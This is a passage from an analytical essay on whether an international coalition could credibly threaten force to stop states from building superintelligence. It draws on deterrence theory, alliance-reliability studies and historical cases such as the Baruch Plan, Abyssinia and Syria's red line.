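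A threat is easy to make, and if it works, the coalition never has to carry it out. If it fails, the project is already under way, and the coalition must decide again whether stopping it is worth a war. A defecting state can foresee this, so it may doubt the threat. But a threat can succeed even if carrying it out would be ruinous. In Schelling's example, people who walk out against the lights can stop a truck as long as the driver believes they won't step back, even though they would be hurt far more in a collision.

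### Giving up the way out

Schelling's remedy was to remove the option of backing down. An army that burns the bridge behind it has to fight if the enemy advances, and an enemy who sees the bridge burn knows this. Chiang Kai-shek, the Chinese Nationalist leader, moved many of his best troops to Quemoy, a small island just off the Communist-held mainland. They would have been so hard to evacuate under fire that they would have had to fight, and the United States would probably have had to help.

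The Western garrison in Berlin worked in a similar way. About 7,000 American soldiers could not have held off the Soviet army, but if they had died there, the United States would have found it hard not to respond. Strategists call such a force a tripwire. A government can also stake its reputation in public, as the US Congress did in 1955 with a resolution on defending Formosa, now Taiwan. Another option is to write the response into standing orders. A Norwegian directive of 1949 told officers to mobilise after an armed attack whether or not the government ordered it, and to assume that any order to stop was false.

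Schelling proposed "the threat that leaves something to chance" for cases where the threatened act is too terrible to carry out deliberately. Hardly anyone would believe that a president would start a nuclear war over half a city. But he might start a smaller fight that could get out of hand, and an opponent who feared that might stop. More recently, War Room, a US Army War College publication, published an essay applying the idea to Taiwan.

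The coalition would find most of these devices hard to copy. It cannot station soldiers at a data centre that a hostile government is building on its own land. Resident inspectors might serve as a weak tripwire in countries that had signed an agreement, because a government that expelled them would reveal a breach. But expelling inspectors would kill no one, unlike an attack on soldiers, and a country that never signed would not have let them in. Parliaments could pass laws that automatically imposed an embargo when inspectors reported a breach, though few would accept automatic airstrikes. The coalition could more easily take a step that might escalate beyond its control. If it cut a project's power supply with a cyberattack, it would not have chosen war, but both sides would know that war had become more likely.

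Article XII of the draft agreement allows any party to strike but doesn't require it, so a government can still back out of the threat. Schelling thought that when deterrence failed, it was usually because somebody had spotted an option that the threatening government had neglected to close off. A defector who read Article XII would spot several. For example, a nervous government could decide that the evidence fell short of "credible" or ask for another round of sanctions.

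Governments may be unwilling to bind themselves tightly to a threat. Reiter (2025), in *Tied Hands and the Search for Credibility*, re-examines the main Cold War crises and argues that leaders nearly always kept a way out because they feared being dragged into the wrong war. On his reading, Truman, Eisenhower and Kennedy did not send small contingents to Europe as tripwires, and the Soviet system known as Dead Hand never gave a computer the power to start a nuclear war. He argues that leaders avoid some such devices because they would work. If he is right, the coalition's members will want exits in their declaration, and defectors will look for them.

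### Paying now or paying later

*Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon, 1997) gave the standard names to two ways a leader can show that a threat is serious: tying hands and sinking costs. A leader ties hands by ensuring that backing down later would hurt him, for instance by making a public promise that voters will punish him for breaking. A leader sinks costs by spending money up front that he can't recover whatever happens, for instance by mobilising troops. The prospect of either loss puts off leaders who are not serious. If a statement alone could make a rival give way, every bluffer would issue one, and rivals would learn to ignore them.

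Fearon modelled each method as a game. When both sides play their best strategies, leaders never bluff, meaning they never take on the costs and then fail to respond to a challenge. They do better on average by tying their hands than by sinking costs, but tying their hands also creates a greater risk of war. Fearon acknowledged that the logic that rules out bluffing in his model doesn't seem to hold in every real case, and he left the reason as an open question. Reiter expects leaders to prefer sunk costs, which strengthen a threat while leaving them free to stay out of a war.

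The two methods overlap in practice. Branislav Slantchev argues that military moves combine them, since they cost something whatever happens and make it harder to back down. In *International Institutions*, Martin (2010) applies the same distinction to institutions, which can bind their members or serve as costly signals of what the members want.

When first announced, the declaration would give a defecting state only weak evidence that the threat was real. A few leaders would have made a promise they might be embarrassed to break, but making it would have required almost no spending or sacrifice. The evidence would be stronger if they then paid for inspectors and surveillance, kept forces ready, and gave up their own work towards ASI.

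### Is a threat made for one's own survival different?

Leaders who expected to die might need none of these devices. If Anyone Builds It predicts that leaders who expect ASI to kill them and their children will sincerely help to enforce a ban. Schelling's work gives this some support. He wrote that nobody doubted American troops would defend California, but he had heard Frenchmen doubt that they would defend France. Britain's decision to go to war over Poland had been a matter of calculation, but nobody imagined that Churchill had sat up all night checking whether fighting on the beaches was the right policy. If an ASI built abroad really would kill everyone in Washington, a promise to stop it seems more like a promise to defend California than a promise to defend France.

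The comparison holds for the motive but not for the act. An invasion of California would be obvious, and the defenders would already be there. The coalition would have to send its forces into another country because of a forecast. Schelling retold a story about the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev, who liked to remark that Berlin was not worth a war to the West. When somebody pointed out that it was not worth one to him either, he replied that the West would "have to cross a frontier". A defector could say the same, since its data centre is on its own soil, and its threat to retaliate would be easier to believe than the coalition's threat to attack.

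The survival argument also depends on leaders believing their own warnings that ASI would kill everyone. A defector would look for actions that made little sense unless the belief was real. The coalition's members would sacrifice the most by halting their own AI development, since they would lose revenue, military advantages and perhaps their lead over rivals. If a government gave the warning while its companies trained ever larger models, a defector could reasonably conclude that it only objected to somebody else getting there first. Oscar Delaney makes a similar point about MAIM in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*. He thinks the United States would probably escalate if China attacked American AI projects while racing ahead with its own, and that a China frightened enough to attack would probably also agree to restrain itself.

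If the members scrapped their chips as well, their threat would be more believable because they would have given up an alternative to force. A coalition that keeps its chips can respond to a defector by trying to build superintelligence first. Without them, it can use only persuasion, pressure and force.

A halt by the United States would be stronger evidence of fear of ASI than a halt by Germany, because the United States would be giving up far more. A country that was losing the race might support a halt just to hold back the leader. Even a halt by the leader might not show that it was willing to fight to stop ASI. On the invented figures used earlier for a defector, a government that saw more than about a 9 per cent chance of destruction would choose not to build ASI even without a threat. The leader might therefore halt only because it puts the danger at 10 per cent, and a government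 could believe that and still refuse to fight a nuclear power over it.

### The choice at the moment of the test

Suppose a defector has begun a project and sanctions have not stopped it. The coalition can strike or let the project continue. Let q be the chance that the project is real and would succeed, s the chance that a strike would stop it, and W the loss the coalition would avert. Let e be the chance that the strike leads to nuclear war, N the cost of that war, and k the other costs, such as dead civilians and lost trade. A coalition that cares only about the average outcome strikes if

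q × s × W > e × N + k

These numbers, like the defector's, are illustrative. Let q and s both be 0.5, W be 100, N be 90 and k be 2. A W of 100 represents leaders who are certain that a finished ASI would kill everyone. The left-hand side is 25. If the chance of nuclear war is 0.2, the right-hand side is 20 and the coalition strikes. If the chance is 0.3, the right-hand side is 29 and the coalition holds back. The tipping point is just under 0.26, and the table shows how it moves when one assumption changes.

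| Assumption changed | Left-hand side | Highest chance of nuclear war the coalition accepts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25 | 26% |
| Better evidence about the project (q = 0.8) | 40 | 42% |
| Leaders see a 50% chance that ASI kills everyone (W = 50) | 12.5 | 12% |
| Leaders see a 10% chance (W = 10) | 2.5 | 0.6% |
| Leaders think nuclear war half as bad (N = 45) | 25 | 51% |

The risk of nuclear war that leaders will accept depends heavily on how strongly they believe ASI is dangerous. If they are certain that it is, they will accept a one in four chance of nuclear war. If they put the danger at 10 per cent, as many experts do, they will accept only about one in 180. Leaders who hold this weaker belief might well have sincerely halted their own projects, but they would still back down if the defector had nuclear weapons.

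The leaders might still strike a country that has neither nuclear weapons nor a nuclear-armed protector. With no risk of nuclear war, the convinced leaders weigh a gain of 25 against a loss of 2, and even the leaders at 10 per cent slightly favour striking. Such a country should therefore find the threat fairly easy to believe.

A nuclear-armed defector is the hard case because it can raise e. It only has to convince the coalition that the chance of retaliation is more than about a quarter. It could put its missiles on alert, or announce that it would treat a strike on its data centres as an attack on the nation. Schelling thought the West stayed out of Hungary in 1956 for a similar reason. Moscow seemed likely enough to fight that Hungary was not worth the risk, even though Western governments did not believe that a war would hurt them more than the Soviet Union.

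The defector's threat of nuclear retaliation is also hard to believe, because a government that launched nuclear missiles over a wrecked data centre would be inviting its own destruction. A coalition might reasonably decide that the defector is bluffing and attack anyway. But Schelling also warned that even a responsible government finds it hard to guarantee its own moderation in every circumstance, and the coalition would be relying on that moderation to keep its cities safe.

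Leaders' fear for their own lives makes the threat sincere, but it also weakens the threat against a nuclear power. A leader who thinks mainly of his own family will find nuclear war almost as frightening as extinction, so I have set N close to W. Someone who cared equally about all future generations would set N much lower, because a nuclear war would probably leave survivors.

The threat of a milder attack would be easier to believe. Suppose covert sabotage had a 0.2 chance of stopping the project and a 0.05 chance of starting a nuclear war. With the other figures unchanged, the coalition would compare 10 with 6.5 and go ahead. But the defector would expect its project to survive the sabotage four times out of five. On the earlier figures, a government that saw a 5 per cent danger in ASI gave up only if it expected the coalition to stop it nearly half the time. The defector could therefore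 believe the threat of sabotage and carry on anyway, while doubting the threat of a stronger attack that would make it stop if it believed it.

Delaney suggests that gradual escalation could convince a rival that the attacker was serious. He thinks China might need to do this because it has issued many "final warnings" that had few consequences. If China expected American ASI to leave it almost powerless, he estimates a roughly 60 per cent chance that Chinese attacks would delay American AI by at least six months. If they did, he gives about the same chance that the United States would back down rather than risk a world war. These are one researcher's judgements, but they concern the two countries best placed to build ASI, both of which have nuclear weapons.

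### What backing down would cost

In the formula above, a coalition that holds back suffers only the harm from the project itself. If its leaders had committed themselves to striking, they would also suffer a penalty for breaking their word. At a 30 per cent chance of nuclear war, striking was worse than holding back by 4, so a penalty of more than 4 would make striking the better choice. At 50 per cent, the penalty would have to exceed 22. Political scientists disagree about how large such penalties are.

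The penalty leaders face at home for backing down is called audience costs, a term from a 1994 article by Fearon. In his model, leaders who would suffer for backing down can make more believable threats, and democracies have the advantage because their leaders suffer more. *The Cost of Empty Threats* (2011), by Jack Snyder (not Glenn Snyder, who wrote about denial) and Erica Borghard, examined crises since 1945 and found hardly any evidence of this. Leaders thought it unwise to make threats that committed them unambiguously. Voters cared more about whether a policy was sound than whether it was consistent, and they cared about their country's honour whether or not a leader had made a threat.

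Survey experiments give the theory more support. In *Backing out or Backing In?* (Levy and colleagues, 2015), presidents in hypothetical crises lost respondents' support when they abandoned a threat and, to a lesser extent, when they entered a conflict after promising to stay out. But people may punish a hypothetical president more readily than a real one, because a hypothetical war doesn't endanger anyone they know.

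Voters who feared ASI might punish a leader for letting a project continue even if he had signed no declaration, and those who didn't might thank him for avoiding a war. The declaration would probably matter most to an undecided public. Even then, the defector would have to understand the domestic politics of the country threatening it, and some coalition members would have no competitive elections in which voters could punish a leader.

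Backing down might also damage a government's reputation abroad. Schelling thought the United States had to defend Berlin largely because Soviet leaders would otherwise doubt its promises elsewhere. In his 2001 doctoral thesis, *What causes credibility?*, Daryl Press tested this against American and British archives from the Berlin and Cuba crises of 1958 to 1962. The Soviet Union repeatedly made threats in those years and then backed down, yet its credibility grew. British and American officials worried constantly about their own reputations, but they judged Soviet threats by the current balance of power and interests, not by past Soviet behaviour. Press found much the same among German leaders in the 1930s, who believed British and French threats when the military balance favoured the Allies and dismissed them once it no longer did.

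Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo (2015) argue in *Revisiting Reputation* that Press looked too late for evidence that reputation matters. By the time a crisis begins, an opponent's record has already shaped officials' view of what it cares about, so they seldom need to mention the record. Before Argentina invaded the Falkland Islands in 1982, for example, its foreign minister took Suez and Rhodesia as evidence that Britain would not fight, which the papers from the crisis itself would not show.

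Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo counted how often states faced new challenges, using a data set of 2,332 militarised disputes between 1816 and 2001. They scored a state's reputation as bad if it had yielded without using force, and reduced that penalty over ten years. After controlling for military capability, alliances, democracy and how often a state got into disputes, they found that a state that had yielded the year before was more than twice as likely to face a challenge as one that had not yielded for a decade. The increase was still about 60 per cent when they left out the country to which the state had yielded, so other countries drew the lesson too. The effect persisted after a change of leader.

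The effect of yielding did not carry over well from one kind of dispute to another. Yielding over territory made a new territorial challenge more than fifteen times as likely, but yielding over other matters had a far smaller and statistically insignificant effect on territorial challenges.

I find the case that reputation has some effect stronger than the case that it has none. The statistics can't show what any leader was thinking, and some states may both back down and get challenged because of weaknesses that the controls miss. But Press's archives cover only a handful of crises, and Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo have a good explanation for why he didn't find an effect in them. *Dovish Reputation Theory*, a later study, finds that a war can damage a country's reputation for resolve by leaving it visibly weary, so a coalition should not necessarily fight to look tough.

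The coalition would start with no record of acting on threats over ASI. If Press is right, this would not matter as long as its power and its interest in stopping ASI were obvious. If Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo are right, its members' firmness in past border disputes would help only a little, and other governments would watch closely how the coalition handled the first illegal data centre.

### Clear lines and vague ones

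The coalition would have to decide how precisely to say in advance what it would punish. Schelling's best argument for precision was the example of Berlin. The Western powers had firmly committed themselves to the western part of the city, which their troops occupied, but their commitment to the city as a whole was vague. That vagueness let them interpret their duty as not requiring force when the Berlin Wall went up in 1961. He compared the way opponents exploit vagueness to the behavior of a child told not to go in the water. The child dips his feet in, then stands up, then wades, and soon his parents are calling to him not to swim out of sight. Delaney thinks a country could approach ASI in the same way, through a series of training runs each slightly larger than the last.

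On the other hand, if the line is precise, a defector knows exactly how far it can safely go. Delaney points out that nobody has specified what a Russian jet or drone would have to do before a NATO country shot it down, and he thinks the uncertainty still restrains Russia. Vagueness also spares the coalition from choosing between war and humiliation over a trivial breach.

The United States ran into both problems in Syria. In August 2012 President Obama said his red line would be "a whole bunch of chemical weapons moving around or being utilized", and that crossing it would change his calculus. He did not say how much was too much or how he would respond. Syrian government forces carried out small chemical attacks over the following months. Then, on 21 August 2013, a sarin attack near Damascus killed more than 1,400 people by the American government's count. Obama prepared to strike, but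 the British Parliament voted against taking part, and he asked Congress for approval. Before Congress voted, Russia proposed that Syria surrender its chemical weapons. Syria gave up about 1,300 tonnes of declared chemicals, but its forces used sarin again in 2017.

The red line failed to deter the attack. The threat of a strike then led Syria to disarm, though incompletely, and Obama might never have carried it out. People who favour clear lines can blame the loose wording, and the small attacks do resemble the child wading in. People who favour vagueness can reply that Obama should never have drawn a line he was reluctant to enforce. More Americans opposed the strike than supported it despite Obama's warning, which fits Snyder and Borghard's view of voters. Some critics later blamed the episode for Russia's seizure of Crimea in 2014. A single case can't settle whether they were right, and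 on Press's account Moscow would have considered how much Ukraine mattered to Washington rather than Obama's record in Syria.

Berlin suggests a compromise in which the line is exact but the response is left open. The boundary of the western sectors was exact, but the West had not specified how it would respond if Soviet troops crossed it. For ASI, the coalition could publish a limit on chips or computation and leave open whether a breach would bring sanctions, sabotage or bombing. A defector could not then pretend to have stayed within the limit, and the coalition could answer a small breach with a small step, though the defector might still hope for the mildest response. An exact limit would also deprive coalition members of an excuse for doing nothing, so if Reiter is right about governments, some members will argue for a vaguer limit.

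## Would rival great powers make the threat together and keep to it?

Each government in the coalition would have its own estimate of the danger and its own reasons to let another act first. The United States and China would have to be at the centre, and they would go on competing over trade, technology and Taiwan while jointly threatening everyone else.

### What a second great power adds

American aircraft could already reach a data centre in most countries, so China's would add little to the coalition's striking power. China's signature matters more because it would leave a state that built ASI without a possible protector. In the 1980s the United States went easy on Pakistan's nuclear weapons programme because it needed Pakistan's help against the Soviet army in Afghanistan. A small state building ASI could hope for similar indulgence from whichever great power found it useful. If the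 United States and China had both promised to stop the project, neither would protect the state, and a strike on it would be much less likely to start a nuclear war.

An embargo needs partners too, because a defector could get round one that left out any large supplier. The Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, Taiwan's TSMC makes most of those chips, and South Korean companies make much of the memory used with them. China is also building its own chip industry.

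Joint action would also look more legitimate. If the United States bombed a foreign data centre alone, other governments would suspect it of trying to cripple a competitor. They would have less reason for suspicion if China had also asked for the strike, though some would still think two rich powers were protecting their lead over everyone else.

### Why each member might wait for another

An alliance that deters attack protects all its members, whoever pays for it. The economists Mancur Olson and Richard Zeckhauser modelled the consequences in *An Economic Theory of Alliances* (1966). In their model, each member spends until another dollar would buy it less than a dollar's worth of security, ignoring the benefit to its allies. The members therefore spend less in total than they would if they decided together. The largest member pays more than its share, and a small ally may pay almost nothing,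 because the large one has already bought about as much protection as the small one wants. Olson and Zeckhauser found that NATO members with bigger economies tended to spend a larger share of their income on defence in 1964.

The coalition could probably live with this if free-riding only affected the bill for satellites and inspectors. The United States and China could afford to pay for both. Deciding who should strike is harder, because one strike may be enough and nobody wants to be the country that the defector retaliates against. The sociologist Andreas Diekmann described this problem in 1985 as the volunteer's dilemma. Suppose n members could each stop a project. Acting costs the volunteer c, and every member loses G if nobody acts. If the members can't agree on who should go, and each does the best it can given what the others are likely to do, the chance that nobody acts is

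(c / G)^(n / (n − 1))

| Members able to act | c is 10% of G | c is 50% of G | c is 80% of G |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 1% | 25% | 64% |
| 6 | 6% | 44% | 77% |
| 15 | 8% | 48% | 79% |

In this model, if only one country could act, it would always do so, because acting would harm it less than letting the project succeed. Much of the risk that nobody acts comes from adding a second country, because each can now hope that the other will act instead. The risk is small when countries think acting would harm them far less than ASI would, and large when they fear retaliation nearly as much as ASI.

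Real governments can talk to each other, so the coalition could avoid the dilemma by deciding in advance who would act against each kind of target. Article XII of the draft agreement entitles every party to act but doesn't specify which one would.

Letting any member act also has the opposite drawback, because the most nervous government can decide for everyone. Suppose six members make errors independently, and each has a 5 per cent chance of mistaking a harmless project for an attempt at ASI. There is then a 26 per cent chance that at least one will do so. Requiring unanimity would nearly eliminate false alarms, but if each member had a 90 per cent chance of recognising a real breach, all six would recognise it only 53 per cent of the time. If four votes were enough, the coalition would approve action in 98 per cent of real cases and almost never in response to a false alarm. Real members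 would share intelligence and therefore mistakes, so every rule would be less reliable than these figures suggest. Majority voting still looks the best of the three, although it takes time and great powers seldom accept it on matters of war.

In *Chain Gangs and Passed Bucks* (1990), Thomas Christensen and Jack Snyder tried to explain why allies sometimes rush into war together and sometimes wait too long. In 1914 Europe's leaders thought that the side that attacked first would win quickly. None of them could risk losing an ally, so one country's war pulled in the rest. In the 1930s leaders thought defence was strong and wars would be slow, and Britain, France and the Soviet Union each hoped that another would take on the burden of stopping Germany. ASI could produce either pattern. A government that expected a rival project to become unstoppable within weeks might follow its most aggressive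 partner into a strike, while one that thought it had several years would be tempted to leave the problem to others. Experts disagree about how fast AI will progress, so a coalition could contain both kinds of government.

### Do allies keep their word?

Political scientists have counted how often states honoured their alliances when war came. Two studies in the 1980s found rates of 27 and 23 per cent, according to *Measuring alliance reliability* (Storm, 2023), a report for the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment. Both measured only whether a state had joined its ally's war. In *Reevaluating Alliance Reliability*, Leeds, Long and Mitchell (2000) looked at what each treaty had promised. Many treaties applied only to a particular enemy or region, and many did not require anyone to fight. Allowing for these limits, they found that states had kept their promises 74.5 per cent of the time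 between 1816 and 1945.

In *Reassessing the fulfillment of alliance commitments in war*, Berkemeier and Fuhrmann (2018) revised the data and extended them to 2003. They found that states had honoured only 50 per cent of their commitments, 66 per cent before 1945 and 22 per cent afterwards. Over the whole period, states honoured 41 per cent of defence pacts and 74 per cent of alliances that promised a joint attack. The coalition's promise to strike a country that has attacked nobody resembles an offensive alliance more than a defence pact. But states usually sign offensive alliances when they already have a war in mind, whereas the coalition might have to wait for decades.

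Storm thinks these studies make alliances look less reliable than they are. They count only alliances that faced a war between states, so an alliance that deters every attacker never enters the sample. They also count a commitment as fulfilled only if the ally joins the fighting. On this measure, the United States has not fulfilled any alliance commitment since 1945, although most of its alliances have survived. In the Taiwan Strait crisis of 1958, for example, the US Navy escorted Nationalist supply ships towards Quemoy while Communist guns shelled the island. The United States did not go to war, but its help mattered a great deal to the defenders.

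The 41 per cent figure is closer to the chance that a defence pact holds after somebody has decided to test it. Storm is right that it cannot be the chance that a typical pact would hold, but the chance under test is the one that would matter to the coalition once a defector had started building. A cautious defector would wait until the members were quarrelling, so the coalition might deter many states for years and still split when one finally challenged it.

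A coalition of democracies would not necessarily be more dependable either. IGCC's *Why democracies aren't more reliable alliance partners* reports University of California research in which alliance reliability depended on the strategic situation and on members' opportunities to back out, rather than on their form of government. This is mildly encouraging for a coalition that has to include China, but it also means that the members' shared interest in stopping ASI would have to persist as their other interests changed.

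Studies disagree about whether alliances prevent conflict. Jesse Johnson and Brett Ashley Leeds, in *Defense Pacts* (2011), found that states with defence pacts were less likely to become targets of military disputes and no more likely to start them. In *Do Alliances Really Deter?* (2015), Michael Kenwick, John Vasquez and Matthew Powers compared states before and after they formed alliances. They found that conflict became more likely after an alliance formed in the period before nuclear weapons, but did not find this pattern in the nuclear age. States often form alliances because they expect trouble, so some of the later conflict might have happened anyway. The comparison is still a reason to doubt that announcing a coalition always makes conflict less likely.

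Alliances seem to deter better when their members prepare together in peacetime. Rice University's *Allies' military strength, foreign-policy positions important for deterring potential challengers* (2015) describes a study by Leeds and others of disputes between 1816 and 2000. States in alliances with close peacetime military coordination were 23 per cent less likely to be targets than states in alliances that required little. Military strength also mattered more when allies disagreed about foreign policy, and agreement mattered more when an ally was weak. The United States and China disagree about a great deal, so their coalition would have to rely on strength. They would also find it hard to coordinate closely, because joint planning would require each to show the other how it would attack a well-defended data centre.

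### What happened when great powers tried

The Baruch Plan came closer to the declaration than any other formal proposal. In June 1946 the American financier Bernard Baruch proposed to the United Nations that an international authority own or manage every dangerous atomic activity, from uranium mining onwards. The authority would inspect all countries, and violators would face swift and certain punishment. Baruch said there "must be no veto to protect those who violate their solemn agreements". The United States would give up its bombs once the controls were working.

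The Soviet Union wanted states to ban and destroy the bombs first. It also refused to give up its veto in a Security Council where the United States could usually count on a majority. In December 1946, ten members of the UN's atomic energy commission voted for the plan, and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The plan went no further, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949. Dean Acheson, whose committee had overseen the work the plan drew on, thought the punishment clause gave Moscow a reason to object and added no real security, because punishing a great power would mean war whatever the voting rules were.

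An agreement on ASI would avoid one fault of the 1946 Baruch Plan, in which the United States already had the bomb and asked the Soviet Union never to build one. Neither the United States nor China has ASI, so both would be giving up something they don't have. But the United States leads in AI, and a permanent halt would erase that lead and save China the expense of catching up.

States that accept a shared duty to punish may still carry it out only in part, as the members of the League of Nations did. Under Article 16 of the League's Covenant, a member that went to war in breach of its obligations counted as having committed an act of war against all the others. Italy invaded Abyssinia, now Ethiopia, in October 1935. Fifty members agreed that Italy had broken the Covenant, and in November they stopped buying Italian goods and banned arms sales and loans to Italy. But they went on selling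 Italy oil, and Britain left the Suez Canal open to Italian troopships.

Britain and France wanted Italy's help against Germany, and Britain feared that an oil embargo would lead Mussolini to attack its fleet. In December their foreign ministers secretly agreed on a plan to give Italy much of Abyssinia. Public outrage killed the plan, but Italian troops took Addis Ababa in May 1936, and the League dropped its sanctions that summer. Mussolini reportedly told Hitler later that an oil embargo would have forced him to withdraw within a week. The League's members were together much stronger than Italy, but they failed to enforce a promise they had all made in writing because Britain and France, the two most important members, needed Italy against Germany.

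In the 1960s the United States approached the Soviet Union about stopping China's nuclear weapons programme. William Burr and Jeffrey Richelson reconstructed the episode from American archives in *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"* (2000). In July 1963 President Kennedy told Averell Harriman, his negotiator in Moscow, to find out whether Khrushchev would act against the programme or accept American action. Khrushchev played down the danger and would not discuss it. In September 1964 President Johnson and his advisers decided against an unprovoked American attack but agreed to ask the Soviet Union about joint action. The Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, showed no interest. China tested its first bomb three weeks later.

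Five years later, after Soviet and Chinese soldiers had fought on their border, the American and Soviet positions had reversed. In August 1969 a Soviet diplomat asked a State Department official over lunch how the United States would react if the Soviet Union destroyed China's nuclear facilities. American officials made it known that they would be seriously concerned. President Nixon had already concluded that it would be against American interests for the Soviet Union to crush China, and in February 1972 he went to Beijing.

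In both episodes, the power that felt less threatened by China's bomb saw no reason to help its main rival remove it. For the United States in 1969, China was becoming useful against the Soviet Union. The declaration's premise is supposed to prevent this, because neither power would gain from a superintelligence that kills everyone. But both powers would have to believe that premise at the same time. If Washington thought an ASI project in a third country was deadly and Beijing thought it was merely ambitious, Beijing could demand concessions on Taiwan or trade in return for its consent, or wait.

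Cooperation against the spread of nuclear weapons went much better. Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman's *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime* (2015) explains the Non-Proliferation Treaty as a bargain in which each superpower held back its own allies because the other was doing the same. Moscow wanted above all to keep West Germany from getting the bomb, and Washington could help with that. The superpowers also shared information. In August 1977 the Soviet Union told the United States that South Africa seemed to be preparing a nuclear test in the Kalahari Desert. The United States confirmed this with its own satellites and joined other countries in pressing South Africa not to test.

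This is the best evidence that bitter rivals can police other states together for decades. It also required much less of them than the declaration would, because both superpowers kept their nuclear weapons and the treaty preserved their advantage over everyone else. A closer parallel for ASI would be an agreement under which the United States and China kept building it while stopping other countries from trying. They might find that attractive, but it would not protect them from each other's projects, or protect other countries from either of them.

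### The wartime coalitions

MIRI's essay *The Coalition* looks to war for examples of rivals who did accept heavy costs. It lists seven coalitions:

- the Greek cities that fought Persia in 481–479 BC
- the Holy League of Spain, Venice and the Papal States against the Ottomans (1571–73)
- the Crimean War alliance against Russia (1854–56)
- the Allies of the First World War
- the Allies of the Second World War
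- the Chinese Nationalists and Communists against Japan (1936–46)
- the coalition against Islamic State (2014–19)

Several wartime coalitions have united recent enemies. Russia and Japan had fought a war nine years before they became allies in 1914, and the Chinese Nationalists and Communists suspended their civil war to fight Japan.

These cases show that states can form an effective coalition despite hatred and mistrust. But in nearly all of them, the enemy had already attacked somebody or seized territory before the coalition formed. The Soviet Union signed a pact with Nazi Germany in 1939 and joined the Allies only after Germany invaded it in 1941, and the United States entered the war after Japan attacked Pearl Harbor. The Greek cities support MIRI's argument best, because they organised while the Persian army was still on its way, but even they had fought off a Persian landing at Marathon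 nine years earlier. A superintelligence might give no such warning, and its first attack might leave nobody to form a coalition.

MIRI concedes that people could object that the danger from ASI is not clear, external or defeatable, but expects the danger to become clearer with time. That is plausible, since alarming incidents with weaker systems could persuade governments before it was too late. But the coalition would then depend on there being enough time between the first convincing evidence and the first uncontrollable system, and nobody knows how long that interval would be.

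Coalitions of this kind also tend not to last. By MIRI's dates, the longest of the seven held together for ten years, while the halt might need to continue for decades. Chinese Nationalist troops attacked a Communist army in January 1941, during the war against Japan. Venice made a separate peace with the Ottomans in 1573, and Russia's new Bolshevik government made one with Germany in 1918. MIRI accepts that coalitions last only as long as the threat does. A successful halt would make the threat feel less urgent every year, even though the knowledge needed to build ASI would remain. Some members would then begin to question why they were giving up their AI industries.

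### Who would deter the United States or China?

All seven coalitions fought an outside enemy. The leading members of a coalition against ASI would be the United States and China, the two states best placed to build it. Under Scher and colleagues' draft, the Executive Council begins with only these two members and decides by consensus. If American intelligence discovered a secret Chinese project, China could block any recommendation to act against it.

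The United States could still act alone under Article XII, so the possibility of an American attack would remain China's main reason to fear punishment. On the invented figures used earlier, a chance of nuclear war above about one in four deterred even leaders who were certain that ASI would kill everyone, and a far smaller chance deterred less convinced ones. Either power could probably make retaliation seem likely enough to stop the less convinced leaders, and perhaps the convinced ones too.

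Arms-control treaties between nuclear powers mostly rely on the milder threat that if one side cheats, the other will stop complying. A Chinese government tempted to build ASI in secret would know that, if the United States found out, American companies would start racing again. This threat is easy to believe because carrying it out risks no immediate war and American companies would be glad to race. But a US president who was sure that ASI would kill everyone could not sensibly respond to a Chinese project by starting an American one, though a president who put the danger at 10 per cent might well do so. The threat to resume racing is therefore most believable from leaders who are only moderately worried about ASI, unlike the threat to attack, which is most believable from leaders who are terrified of it.

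Majority voting would stop an accused member from blocking a verdict. The supplement to *If Anyone Builds It* describes a fifteen-seat Council in which a majority could find against China over its objection. Other governments would then know whom to sanction, and China would find it harder to dismiss the evidence as an American invention. Acheson's objection to the Baruch Plan would still apply, because attacking a nuclear power would be just as dangerous after a vote.

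### A coalition of middle powers

Another proposal is for middle powers to form a coalition that would try to deter everyone, including the United States and China, from building ASI. The coalition would not need the superpowers' consent. Middle powers cannot win a race to ASI and have little say over whether the winner keeps control of it. Even if the winner kept control, they would have to hope that the winner respected their independence.

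Members would ban exports of AI hardware and software to countries outside a shared verification system, and restrict imports of AI services from them. They would publish a series of red lines, each tied to a penalty that members would impose jointly. As a country's AI research became more dangerous, the penalties would progress from tighter export controls to targeted sanctions, broad embargoes and complete economic isolation. In extreme cases, members could treat the research as equivalent to an armed attack and claim a right to defend themselves.

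The agreement would take effect once its members accounted for at least 20 per cent of both world economic output and world population, so countries could sign without having to confront a superpower while the group was still small. The population threshold is harder to meet than it looks. The European Union, Britain, Japan, Canada and South Korea together easily exceed 20 per cent of world output but have less than a tenth of the world's people. The European Union and India alone would roughly satisfy both conditions. Without India, the coalition would need a long list of poorer countries, many of which trade heavily with China.

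The proposers hope that membership would spread as the disadvantages of staying out grew. Either superpower could badly hurt the other by joining, so both might eventually prefer joining to being the last one outside. The middle powers have some leverage because they include the countries that make essential chip-making machines and memory chips.

One critic objected that members would suffer collectively in theory but not in practice, because the United States could approach them separately and give each a reason to leave. Japan and most of Europe need American military protection more than they need access to AI services, and Washington could threaten to withdraw that protection. China could put similar pressure on countries that depend on its market. The critic also thought that a superpower that expected ASI within two to five years would accept enormous economic losses for a chance at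 a decisive advantage.

In reply, the proposers accepted that their first version had not dealt with pressure on individual members, and suggested very heavy penalties for leaving. They argued that a government would be hard to tempt away if it believed that ASI would probably kill its people and would, at best, leave its country under a superpower's permanent control. They also expected economic measures to slow the superpowers, giving the middle powers time to take military deterrence more seriously.

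This reply makes the coalition depend almost entirely on its members' conviction. A government that shared the proposers' fears might resist strong pressure, but heavy penalties for leaving would also put off cautious governments that might otherwise join. The military part of the plan is the weakest, because only Britain, France and India among the likely members have nuclear weapons, and it is hard to imagine any of them bombing a data centre in Texas. The coalition seems more useful for making racing less attractive and bringing the superpowers to negotiate than for stopping either of them by force.

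### Where governments stood at the end of 2026

The United States and China first held official talks on AI risks in Geneva in May 2024. They returned to the subject in 2026, but neither is known to have proposed a ban on ASI or a threat to enforce one. In May, Beijing confirmed that the two countries would hold a formal dialogue on AI governance. Both worried about misuse by terrorists and criminal gangs, according to South China Morning Post's *China and US to hold dialogue on AI governance, Beijing confirms* (2026). In September they discussed AI for the first time in their regular trade consultations, according to a Chinese commerce ministry statement reported in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

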